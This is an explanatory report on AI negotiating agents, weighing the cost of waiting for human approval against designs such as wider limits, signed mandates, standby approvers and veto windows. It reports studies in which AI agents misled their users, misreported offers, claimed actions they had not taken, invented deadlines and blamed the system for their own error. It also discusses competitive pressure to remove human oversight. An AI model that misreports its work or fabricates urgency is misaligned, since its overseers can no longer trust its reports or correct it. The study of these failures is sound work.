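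Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's *Accountability to Constituents: A Two-Edged Sword* (1984) helps to explain why results differ. When negotiators did not expect to work with the other side again, accountability made them more combative and worsened joint results. When they did expect future cooperation, it improved joint results. Presumably, representatives try to get what their group wants, and a group that has to keep dealing with the other side wants an agreement that works.

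A three-year software contract looks more like the cooperative case, since the firm and its customer will deal with each other long after they settle the discount. A one-off sale of surplus equipment is closer to the combative case.

Accountability may also explain some of the conflicting results on time pressure. In *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, Mosterd and Rutte (2000) used a game modelled on "chicken", in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Under time pressure, people who bargained for themselves became less competitive and agreed more often, while people who bargained for constituents became more competitive and agreed less often.

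If that result holds outside the laboratory, the general finding that time pressure makes agreement more likely is a poor guide to referrals. The director negotiates on behalf of a firm, so they may stubbornly refuse a request that arrives ten minutes before the deadline rather than quickly approve it. An AI agent may not react to accountability as the human participants did.

### When the wait is a surprise

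Car salespeople often leave a customer sitting at the desk while they "talk to the manager". In *Getting a Break in Bargaining*, Desai and Jindal argue that an interruption like this can make the customer want the product more, and suggest that it can change how much the customer will pay. Economists usually assume instead that buyers know what they will pay before the haggling starts, so a delay can only add to the cost of bargaining.

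*When Waiting Pays*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments in which students in person and more than 400 American adults online bargained over mugs, tumblers and USB drives. Sometimes the seller broke off unexpectedly, for instance to take an important phone call. In one experiment, 64% of people offered a fixed price bought the item, compared with 87% of those who bargained and had an unexpected wait. Bargaining without a wait gave much the same results as a fixed price, so the pause rather than the haggling seems to have made the difference. A 90-second wait sometimes raised the price as well.

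Buyers who have waited may conclude they must really want the item, or they may feel that leaving would waste the time they spent. *Does Bargaining Increase Product Valuation?* (2020), an earlier draft, favoured the second explanation, known as the sunk-cost fallacy, but the published version describes its evidence on the cause as preliminary. Some buyers also said they liked having more time to think, so the pause may have helped them too.

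The draft attributes 21% to 39% of the extra profit from bargaining to buyers valuing the product more. The rest comes from charging different buyers different prices, which doesn't require waiting.

The effect disappeared when buyers knew about the delay in advance, so it is hard for a firm to rely on. A buyer who has dealt with the software firm's agent before will expect a wait for anything above 15%. Announcing approval times at the start could prevent misunderstandings, but it would also remove the surprise.

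A pause can lead to a better deal only if the buyer also stays in the negotiation. A person in an experiment has little else to do for 90 seconds, but a 95-minute wait gives the software buyer time to call another vendor. On eBay, slower counteroffers from sellers led to fewer sales. The goods in Desai and Jindal's experiments were also inexpensive, whereas a company buying software for three years may have a purchasing team that compares offers on paper.

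An AI agent that normally answers in seconds could easily surprise a new buyer with a short pause, using a timer and without asking anybody. But if it then told the buyer that it had been consulting a director, it would be lying, and a buyer who found out would have good reason to doubt its next claim about its limits.

### Who should get an exception?

The $85,000 limit, like the surprise pause, can work without anyone considering the particular buyer. Judgement becomes valuable when the firm wants to keep the higher price without losing customers who can't pay it.

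Suppose the agent holds to $85,000 but may ask the director for an exception. A perfect director would approve exceptions for the buyers who can pay only $82,000 or $84,000, and refuse them for the other two. At the split-the-difference prices, the firm would earn $1,000, $2,000, $5,000 and $5,000 from the four buyers, or $3,250 on average. That is $750 a year more than it earns with no limit or with a rigid one.

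But a buyer who can pay $88,000 will also ask for an exception. If the director says yes to everyone, prices return to what they were without a limit and the average returns to $2,500. The average is also $2,500 if the director decides by tossing a coin, so the $750 depends entirely on telling a tight budget from a bluff. A director who knows the customer may be able to do that in a minute, while one who doesn't may be no better at it after an hour. The firm would still lose any buyer who left during the wait.

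## What do experiments with AI negotiators show about keeping people involved?

A director's judgement is worth waiting for only if it improves deals. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether AI negotiation goes better with a person involved, and their results seem to conflict. Agents that could consult a user earned more in one experiment, while groups in the other gained clearly only when people could hand their decisions to the AI.

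### Where the gain from consulting comes from

Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 simulated negotiations between pairs of AI agents, using eight models and seven games. In half the negotiations, both agents worked alone from written descriptions of what their users wanted. In the other half, one agent had a user, played by the model GPT-5.6 Terra. That agent talked to its user before the negotiation, could ask questions during it, and needed the user's consent to the final deal.

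Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. When the user gave guidance only at the start, the gain was 7.0%. When the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain.

The user's private knowledge doesn't explain the result. In further runs on a smaller set of models and games, agents with a user gained 24.0%, compared with 24.2% when they also had the user's private information from the start and 22.5% when deals no longer needed consent. The user seems to have helped mainly by advising on tactics, such as how high to open and what to concede first. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9, and conceded less each time. Pan and colleagues say their experiments don't fully explain why agents changed their behaviour.

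A firm can give its agent tactical advice before the first offer. Advice at the start produced about half of the full gain in the main experiment and about three quarters in the smaller set. But the advice may have to be specific. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' belongings, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. Telling the software seller's agent to "offer training before a bigger discount" would probably help more than telling it to "negotiate hard".

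The benefit of having a user also depended on the game.

| What the agents negotiated | Change in earnings with a user |
|---|---|
| Price of one good | +35.8% |
| Split of $100 | +25.9% |
| Engineer's hourly rate and contract length | +19.2% |
| Price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Price of a used car | +1.4% |
| Division of food, water and firewood | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Division of books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

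In the first five games, once the two sides agree to a deal, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Only one side had a user in these runs, so the gains might largely cancel out if both firms had a director giving advice. In the last two games, both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently, and having a user made no clear difference.

The gain also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0%, while the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. The eight models tested did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

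The simulated users answered at once, and asking them did not use up a turn, so the experiment can't show how much slow answers reduce earnings. The break-even formula gives a rough estimate. If a user's advice raises earnings by 13.7% and offers disappear at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the agent breaks even at a total wait of ln(1.137)/0.1 hours, or about 77 minutes. For an agent that got its advice at the start, further consultation adds only about 6%, so it breaks even at 36 minutes. The software seller's 95-minute wait would reduce earnings by more than the advice adds in either case.

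### Approving a deal on the agent's word

In 14.3% of the negotiations that included a user, the agent misled its user or invented urgency at least once. It misreported the talks or left out an important alternative in 13.0%, claimed to have done something it had not in 3.3%, and invented urgency in 2.5%. One agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit.

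The rate was 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures are approximate because Pan and colleagues used an AI judge. Its labels agreed well but not perfectly with one researcher's labels for 20 negotiations. Agents that misled their users earned no more than the others, so the behaviour looks more like a fault than a tactic.

This matters to a director who sees only the agent's request. If the buyer wants 18% off and a break clause, and the agent mentions only the 18%, the director approves a contract the buyer hasn't offered. If the agent invents a deadline, the director needlessly gives up time to think, and the harm is greater if the agent also treats silence as consent.

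In one negotiation, an agent told its user that the other side had offered two hats and a ball, when the offer was only the hats. The user told the agent to accept, but refused after the experiment's software attached the exact terms to the request for consent. The agent had noticed its mistake by then and blamed the system. A firm can protect its director the same way, by having ordinary software copy the buyer's terms and deadline into every request.

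Letting the user read the whole negotiation did not make the agents more truthful. They misled the user in 13.9% of runs when the user could read it and 13.4% when the user couldn't. Removing the consent step lowered the rate to 4.3%, probably because the agents had fewer occasions to report to the user. The lower rate is a poor argument for removing that step, since the user also loses the chance to refuse a deal.

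The users in Pan and colleagues' work were language models that could read every request carefully, which people often don't do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Faster checking would help a director with an offer about to expire, but the extra confidence could be harmful if the director's judgments were no more accurate.

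People may also stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails, but they suggest that a firm should keep approval requests few and state their consequences plainly.

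### Do people improve an AI's proposals?

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player. Everyone played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser suggested offers and replies, which the player could change. A coach commented on the player's own plan. A delegate acted for the player, who could not stop or alter what it did. Players could choose not to use the AI on any turn.

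Afterwards, 44% of participants said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Yet only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's combined gain. Groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the best possible result, and access to the delegate added an estimated 8.4 percentage points. The adviser added an estimated 0.6 points and the coach 2.6, but either increase could be due to chance.

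The delegate's advantage is also uncertain, and may well be smaller than 8.4 points. Its p-value was 0.033, but rose to 0.10 after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment with different people. A gain of 8.4 points also puts the delegate groups at about 62%, above the 59.5% that all-AI groups reached in simulation, even though people used the delegate for only about half of their offers.

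Zhu and colleagues think the adviser and coach did little because people altered or ignored good advice. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 31% of coached players changed their offer after the coach commented, and players kept their original decision to accept or reject 96% of the time.

However, the value of the trades suggests that these changes explain only a small part of the difference. Accepted trades proposed with the adviser's help were worth a combined 3.20 to the two traders, almost as much as the delegate's 3.29. The gap was much larger for trades that people proposed without AI, which were worth 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. After allowing for the number of trades, these trades account for almost 90% of the delegate games' lead over the adviser games. Zhu and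 colleagues discuss two possible explanations. The delegate's offers may have encouraged everyone to trade more boldly, or good bargainers may have chosen to trade without AI when the alternative was giving up control.

Time pressure may also explain some of what looks like poor human judgement. Players had 60 seconds for each turn in which they made an offer, and the AI took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. In the adviser games, players had to wait for the suggestion, read it and decide before time ran out, whereas the delegate acted for them. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the delay pushed people towards quick decisions of their own. They suggest repeating the experiment with the same delay in the delegate games, or with the clock stopped while the AI works.

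People accepted an AI's terms much more readily when no offer was at risk. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed on a deal, an AI interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a revised contract. Both people accepted it in 65 of 75 pairs. The new contracts almost always kept the price and added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for pairs without the AI.

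The original deal stayed in force unless both sides accepted the new one, so nobody could lose it by stopping to think. Yang and Nyarko did not score how much each contract was worth, so the experiment can't show whether people were right to accept, and some may have accepted because they enjoyed the interview. A firm could still copy the sequence by having its agent close the deal when a buyer accepts terms within the mandate, then ask the director about improvements.

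### Why the results differ

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Pan and colleagues measured what one side earned, while Zhu and colleagues measured what the whole group gained. Holding out for a better price can raise one side's earnings without making the group richer. In Pan and colleagues' two games where trading could benefit both sides, having a user also didn't help.

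The advice also differed in quality. Pan and colleagues' user was a capable model pursuing a numerical payoff, while Zhu and colleagues' players were people, who often prefer even swaps. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which introduced the chip game, found that people seem to trade by unwritten rules of fairness. An even swap can mean giving up money in a single game between anonymous players, but a supplier who offers one to a regular customer may gain enough trust to make up for the loss.

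Neither experiment gave people much knowledge that couldn't have been written down for the software. They also didn't test the value of knowledge that people may recall only when prompted, such as when a director hears a customer's name and remembers that the customer needs too much support.

The time available differed as well, since the simulated users faced no clock and the human players had less than a minute.

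### Deals without anyone's approval

In Project Deal, people knew things that their AI agents didn't. In December 2025, Anthropic had its AI model Claude interview 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend in a week-long market, and never asked its owner to approve a deal or answer a question. One man's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants generally thought the deals were fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

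Asking "Do you already have one?" would have prevented that purchase. Requiring both parties to approve every deal would probably have prevented it too, but that would have meant 372 requests for deals worth about $22 each. A longer interview might have taken people less time.

Project Deal had no comparison group whose agents needed approval, so it can't show how many mistakes approval would have caught or how many deals it would have lost. The participants' satisfaction is only weak evidence that approval was unnecessary. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had a weaker model without knowing it. The median price was $12, and for the same item the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair.

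If people couldn't recognise a poor price afterwards, they would probably have approved it beforehand. Approval would have been more useful for the snowboard deal, because the owner knew something the agent did not. Anthropic also says the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks companies should deploy such agents.

Software can catch other mistakes without involving a person. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions not to. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and 0.0% for the most capable. A simple profit calculation would catch these contracts instantly, since the agents had the costs and expected demand, but it can't include support costs that nobody has recorded.

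### What another round costs

Liang and Xu also measured how much delay reduces the value of a deal. Their agents took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in theoretically ideal play. Without any penalty for delay, the deals captured 95.4% of the best possible surplus. Liang and Xu then reduced each side's profit for every round after the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a profit of 100 in the first round becomes 90 in the second and 81 in the third. Under the discount factors they chose, from 0.9 down to 0.4, the agents lost 21% to 34% of the best possible surplus to delay.

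These losses come from a stress test and don't measure the effect of real delays, since a round between AI agents takes seconds. Liang and Xu point out that real delays come from slow software, human review and approval procedures, but they deliberately left human approval out of their experiments.

At a withdrawal rate of 0.1 per hour, an offer has a 90% chance of surviving for 63 minutes, 70% for 3.6 hours and 40% for 9.2 hours. The losses would therefore be realistic for a firm whose agent waited at least an hour for approval in every round. If the agent asks only about the final terms, the firm faces that loss once. If it never asks and each round takes ten seconds, the loss is less than 0.1%.

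Extra rounds can also be useful. The most capable models took the longest to agree, at 3.25 rounds, and captured 98.9% of the best possible surplus before any discount. The weakest took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. Requiring approval for every offer would slow down a firm's best agents the most, so it makes more sense to let the agent explore freely and ask for approval when it has found terms worth approving.

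### An experiment with a real wait

No published experiment seems to have varied how long a real person takes to answer an AI negotiator while an offer could expire. Pan and colleagues' agents had a user but no time limit, and the agents in the timed job negotiations had nobody to ask. Gulati and colleagues varied when an agent learned a missing fact, not how long a person took to supply it. Wang and colleagues include penalties for delay, interruption and answering, but only in a mathematical model. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) slowed an AI's replies to people, who lost nothing by waiting.

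In the missing experiment, researchers would recruit people as principals, pay them according to the deals their agents made, and give each person some relevant knowledge that the agent lacked. The researchers would randomly decide whether an agent could act alone or had to ask its principal first. When an agent asked, software would hold the question for one, five or fifteen minutes, chosen at random, before showing it to the person. The delay should be random because people tend to answer easy questions faster. The researchers would also vary how long offers lasted, from an average of ten minutes to an average of an hour.

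With the invented deal values from the software example, an agent acting alone earns 40 on average, and one that asks a principal who never makes mistakes earns 80 if the offer survives. If offers last ten minutes on average, asking would earn 72 after a one-minute delay, 49 after five minutes and 18 after fifteen. It would earn less than acting alone once the delay passed about seven minutes. If offers last an hour on average, asking would earn more than acting alone at all three delays. Real people make mistakes, so the break-even delay would be shorter, and the experiment would measure how much shorter.

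Researchers should let people finish deciding even after an offer has lapsed. In *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), an AI model decided whether to accept simulated laboratory samples, and software rejected a sample if the answer came late. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, late answers would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived in time, because the model reasoned longest where reasoning helped most. Multiplying the share of answers that arrived on time by the average value of an answer predicted about twice the benefit the model actually delivered.

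Directors may show the same pattern. Suppose a director's judgement adds 40 to a deal on average, and half of the answers arrive in time. If quick and slow answers were equally valuable, the firm would gain an average of 20 per request. But if the quick answers concern routine deals and add 5, while the slow ones concern difficult deals and would have added 75, the firm gains 2.5. Recording the late answers would reveal this difference and show which lapsed offers the director would have refused anyway.

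The same experiment could test the agent's summaries. Half the requests would include the exact terms of the offer, and half would include only the agent's summary. If people approved more bad deals when they saw only the summary, the difference would measure the harm from the agent's misreporting.

An experiment needs about 400 negotiations in each group to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of good deals closed. Three delays and two offer lengths make six groups, and agents acting alone under each offer length make two more, for a total of 3,200 negotiations. If each person handled ten, the experiment would need about 320 people, or somewhat more because each person's decisions tend to be similar. Zhu and colleagues' experiment had 243 participants, which is not many fewer.

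## Can the wait be cut without giving the AI open-ended authority?

A firm can shorten the wait without widening the agent's task, either by deciding before the offer arrives or by keeping the offer open until someone can decide.

### Wider limits

The simplest remedy is to raise the agent's ceiling from 15% to 20%. The agent then accepts 18% at 2:01 without waiting for approval. But it may also give 18% to buyers who would have signed at 15%. Each needless discount costs the firm $9,000 over three years, while an 18% deal that the firm would otherwise have lost brings in $6,000. The firm has to win three such deals for every two needless discounts to break even.

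Walmart limits this risk by choosing what its system negotiates. Revilla and Saenz report that the company began with certain product categories and then expanded quickly, for speed as well as savings. In *Why Big Companies Struggle to Negotiate Great Deals*, Ertel (2026) reports that companies such as Walmart and Maersk define the limits and trade-offs beforehand, and that their AI agents have concluded thousands of negotiations with human suppliers. That count covers only completed deals, so it doesn't show how often suppliers wanted something outside the limits.

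Adoption was also easy because, as Ertel notes, nobody would have negotiated many of these small contracts otherwise. The companies therefore gained from any improvement in the terms without giving up a director's judgement, whereas the software firm would give up some of its director's judgement.

Ertel, who advises companies on negotiation, suggests checking past contracts to see how much each term has varied. If nearly every customer ends up with the same liability clause, the firm can let its agent accept the standard version and save the director's time for reviewing discounts.

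### Conditional instructions

A rule such as "18% only with a three-year term" fits the buyer's offer, and a customer who wants one year still gets at most 15%. But a three-year contract with a break clause after the first year could satisfy the rule's wording and still last only one year.

Adding conditions to close such gaps soon becomes unmanageable. Five yes-or-no terms, such as a break clause or free training, produce 32 combinations, and ten produce 1,024. A global consulting firm in Ertel's article preapproved conditional concessions, such as accepting stricter data protection duties if the client made certain security commitments. The list grew so long and restrictive that one lead negotiator said winning a deal within it "never happens". An AI agent could remember a longer list, but the firm's problem was that real offers didn't match the list it had.

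Giving each term a price would work better than listing combinations. The software firm could let its agent accept any three-year deal worth at least $82,000 a year after subtracting the cost of extras. This covers combinations nobody has thought of, as long as the firm has priced every term in them.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, turns conditional instructions into signed digital documents. In an example from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent repeats the request, and the user confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint. This creates a signed "open" mandate that lists the conditions. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase, and the merchant and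 payment companies check it against the open mandate.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software to make these checks, even where a language model handles the conversation. If an agent misread its limit, as some of Liu's did, the software would reject its purchase. The specification also advises that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task. In the documentation, a sample mandate for limited-edition sneakers lasts one hour.

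The part of the mandate with the user's price limit goes to the payment companies, while the merchant receives the part about the goods. This helps hide the limit from the merchant, although a merchant that processes its own payments might still see it.

Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol added support for purchases made while the user is away, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, announced the donation on April 28, 2026, as PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is also developing a framework to show the companies handling a payment what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

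AP2 suits shopping better than haggling. Its standard conditions cover details such as the product, merchant, amount and total budget. A condition like "near the main stage" has to become a list of acceptable tickets, and "three-year term" would need its own product code or a new type of condition. If a request is too vague, the merchant can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase, so the wait returns in cases the instructions didn't foresee.

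### Asking before the answer is urgent

The agent could ask the director about a larger discount before talks begin, or while the buyer is still discussing training and start dates. In Pan and colleagues' main experiment, consulting the user at the start produced about half of the gain from having a user.

The drawback is that many of these questions turn out to be unnecessary. With the earlier invented values, a 95-minute wait loses about 12 on average and an interruption loses 5. Asking in advance loses 5 every time, while asking later loses 17 but only when the agent needs the answer. If the early answer arrives in time, asking ahead loses less on average once the chance of needing it exceeds about 30%.

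By that measure, an agent that refers one offer in five should not consult the director before every negotiation. But if the buyer says at one o'clock that money is tight this year, the chance of a referral may rise to 50%, and the agent should ask the director then. A director who takes 95 minutes to answer would reply at 2:35, about an hour sooner than in the original example.

In GAIA, Zhao and Li's design for business negotiation, the agent must refer anything outside its limits to a human, and getting close to a limit can also trigger a referral. The agent must also gather information before it bargains. In one example, it must know at least 70% of six required facts, so an agent that knows only four (67%) has to ask another question. For the software seller, the required facts could include the contract length and any break clause, so the director would receive one complete request.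 A buyer who wants a quick price might find the questions tiresome.

Early answers can also be worse. Ertel observes that people who must state their minimum terms in advance tend to exaggerate them, because they expect to make concessions later. A director considering a hypothetical discount might allow only 16% to be safe, then approve 18% when a real customer is about to leave.

In one of Ertel's cases, a technology company was renewing a $180 million contract with a much larger partner. The company's negotiators asked the board for permission to explore ideas, including talks with a disliked rival, but not for authority to commit. The board at first balked at speaking to the rival. Over the next few months the rival became a realistic alternative, and the company secured a deal worth nearly $1 billion with its original partner. A minimum fixed at the start would not have reflected that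 alternative.

Ertel concludes that companies should consult decision-makers throughout but wait until the end to approve or reject the deal. Part of the argument, that negotiators make concessions to earn bonuses, doesn't apply to an AI agent. The evidence consists of stories about clients, and the board had months to change its mind, while the software firm has two hours.

### Keeping the offer open

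The agent could reply at 2:01 that it accepts 18%, subject to the director's approval. The buyer gets a quick and encouraging answer and may stop looking elsewhere. But in English law and many other legal systems, an acceptance that adds a condition can count as a counteroffer, which ends the original offer. The reply also makes it harder for the director to ask for 17% afterwards. The agent could more safely say that it has passed the offer on and expects an answer by 3:45. GAIA has software check each draft for this kind of problem, allowing "We're exploring options" but not a promise to order 500 units by Friday.

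If the director is slow, the agent can ask the buyer for more time, and the firm could authorize it to pay for that time. If the director has a 43% chance of missing the deadline and an 80% chance of approving the deal, an extension long enough to guarantee an answer is worth up to about $2,000 to the firm. A $200 credit for waiting until noon tomorrow would be a bargain. In English law, even a small payment can turn the buyer's promise to wait into a binding one, which George Dickinson lacked in 1874. The arrangement fails if the buyer truly has to decide at four, or if customers learn to set short deadlines to collect the credit.

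If time runs out before a human responds, the agent's default can vary by customer or be a counteroffer. The firm could have the agent accept if the customer's last contract was profitable and decline if the customer is new. Or it could let the agent propose 15% off with free training, which was better for both sides in the earlier example, though the buyer may not want training. GAIA uses a cautious default, in which a timeout moves the negotiation into a final state called "STALL", without an agreement. This does little harm to a buyer with 20 suppliers to choose from, but the software firm would lose a good contract.

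### Veto windows and standby approvers

With a veto window, the agent accepts 18% at 2:01, and the director can cancel the deal until noon the next day. Zhu and colleagues suggested veto windows for AI delegates but did not test them.

Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, so a shopping agent there often has a veto window by law. A firm selling a three-year contract has to negotiate one, and the buyer may want the same right or a lower price for accepting the uncertainty. A veto window also works badly when most offers are poor, because a director who overlooks the message leaves the firm with a bad contract. Under an approval rule, the same oversight would only lose an offer the firm didn't want.

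A standby approver is a second person with authority over urgent cases. If the director and the deputy each have a 10% chance of being free in any quarter-hour, the chance that both miss a two-hour window is 19%, compared with 43% for the director alone. Somebody whose job is to answer would be much less likely to miss it.

But a deputy who knows less about the customer may make worse decisions. Suppose the deputy answers in five minutes and catches half of the bad deals, while the director takes 95 minutes and catches them all. At a withdrawal rate of 0.1 per hour, the director's answer is worth more, at 68 against 60. The deputy is the better choice only when the rate is above about 0.19 per hour, so the firm should send urgent requests to the deputy and let the others wait for the director.

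The next table compares several designs using the same invented gains and losses. It assumes that the deadline is firm, that the director works from nine to five with a 10% chance of being free in each quarter-hour, and that every approver catches every bad deal. The figures leave out the cost of people's time and any price the buyer charges for an extension or a veto.

| Design | Average value if silence means no | Average value if silence means yes |
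|---|---|---|
| Let the agent accept every such offer | 40, with no referral | 40, with no referral |
| Use a rule that screens out half of the bad offers | 60, with no referral | 60, with no referral |
| Ask the director at two o'clock | 46 | 63 |
| Ask an hour earlier | 57 | 69 |
| Ask the director and a deputy at two o'clock | 65 | 73 |
| Get an extension until noon the next day | 74 | 77 |
| Accept at once, with a veto until noon the next day | not applicable | 77 |

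When the director is this hard to reach, even a crude rule does better than asking at two o'clock and treating silence as a no. But the best-performing designs need the buyer's consent, which the firm can't count on getting.

### Will agents that never ask win?

Most of these designs still involve a person during or after the talks. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will tend to remove that person. The essay compares "tool AIs", which only supply information for people to act on, with "agent AIs", which act for themselves.

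One of the essay's arguments uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for half of the time a trading system takes to decide, making the software infinitely fast can only double the system's speed. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, so replacing them speeds the system up more. Branwen accepts that laws and fears of rare disasters may slow or stop such replacement, "but the pressure will always be there".

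Branwen also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, people improved the results by choosing among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, and people now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves. A firm that writes its agent's mandate before the talks moves its people into a similar role.

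Drexler reaches a different conclusion in a section of the report headed "AGI agents offer no compelling value". Drexler uses "AGI agents" to mean single, self-improving systems that pursue broad goals. The alternative is a large collection of AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that produces a limited result for a particular task, using limited resources and time. Drexler argues that such services, including ones that develop new services, could do everything people would want from an AGI agent.

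Drexler and Branwen disagree less about speed than this suggests. Drexler accepts that the need for a fast response can be a reason to give AI direct control, as in missile guidance and financial trading. Branwen's argument about delay applies to systems in which a person approves every action, and a bounded service doesn't have to work that way.

Suppose one agent has authority to give one buyer up to 20% off a three-year contract until four o'clock. Another is told to increase the firm's profits in any way it can, with no end date. Both can agree to an 18% discount at 2:01. The second agent's broader goal saves no time on this deal, but it also lets the agent sign exclusive contracts, drop products or keep bargaining next year. Software can be free to act immediately without having open-ended authority. Advertising software, for example, bids in a tenth of a second but can't exceed its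 budget.

The case for open-ended goals therefore has to rest on something other than speed. Branwen also argues that AI systems learn and reason better when they can choose their own actions. Many of these actions are choices about which data to study or how long to think about a problem. The software seller's agent could make those choices, and decide what to ask the buyer, without any power to sign. It would need some authority to test how buyers respond to different discounts, but a limited budget for experiments would be enough.

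A stronger reply for Branwen's side is that the limits on an agent's authority may loosen over time. Each time a rival's agent closes a deal faster, the firm has a reason to widen its own agent's mandate, and many small extensions could add up to open-ended authority. Branwen sees something like this in the US drone programme, where there are signs that operational pressure is leading human overseers to approve decisions without real review.

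However, Amdahl's law limits what a firm can gain by removing the last referrals. If waiting makes a firm lose deals it wanted on 3% of offers, as in the earlier illustration, ending all waiting can save at most that 3%. The pressure to widen the agent's mandate should weaken as rules and standby approvers reduce this loss, while the possible damage from a mistake grows with the agent's authority. A firm can resist the pressure most easily if it measures both the remaining loss and the possible damage.

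Drexler's picture is out of date in one respect. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that *Reframing Superintelligence* neglected foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI agents. Reading it had led the critic to imagine a separate model trained from scratch for each task. A negotiating agent built on a general model can also write contracts, search the web and run programs, so it is no longer limited by a lack of other skills. The limits have to come from its permissions and from separate software that enforces them, as in AP2.

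### The offer nobody foresaw

An urgent offer with terms that no rule covers remains a problem under all of these designs. Suppose the buyer says at 3:40 that its parent company will take the software for twelve subsidiaries if the firm signs by four and agrees not to sell to a particular competitor. No rule sets a price for that promise. The director is still in a meeting, the deputy has no authority over exclusive deals, and the buyer refuses to wait or allow a veto.

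Drexler's best reply is that surprises needing an unplanned, large-scale response at superhuman speed are "likely to be rare". He adds that a person under time pressure could choose quickly from a menu of good options, and that a plan approved in advance could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. But Drexler was writing about strategic decisions by leaders with excellent AI advice. An unusual sales offer is a much smaller surprise and could be far more common.

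The best reply on Branwen's side is that a few such offers could matter more than hundreds of routine ones, and that AI buyers may make more of them. Today a complicated offer usually comes with enough time for people to read it. An AI buyer could put together a twelve-company deal in a minute, expect an answer just as quickly, and take the deal to a rival if none came.

Nobody seems to have counted offers that are both unforeseen and expire too soon to be referred to a human, so existing evidence doesn't settle how common they are. The negotiators in Ertel's article constantly met terms that nobody had preapproved, but the deals in its examples were large and slow. Advertising auctions leave very little time to respond, but their terms are simple enough to set in advance.

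Even a few offers of this kind could be expensive. Suppose a firm gets 10 of them in every 1,000 offers, and the director would approve 5, each worth ten ordinary deals. Missing those 5 costs the firm as much as losing 50 ordinary deals. But if each of the other 5 loses twice what a good one gains, as in the software example, an agent that accepts all 10 also leaves the firm worse off by the value of 50 ordinary deals.

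The agent would have to be right about more than two thirds of the offers it accepted, in the cases where it has the least experience. A dishonest buyer would also choose an unusual offer and a twenty-minute deadline, since both make checking harder. Broader authority would be worthwhile here only if the firm had tested its agent on unusual offers, both genuine and fraudulent, and found that it could tell them apart.
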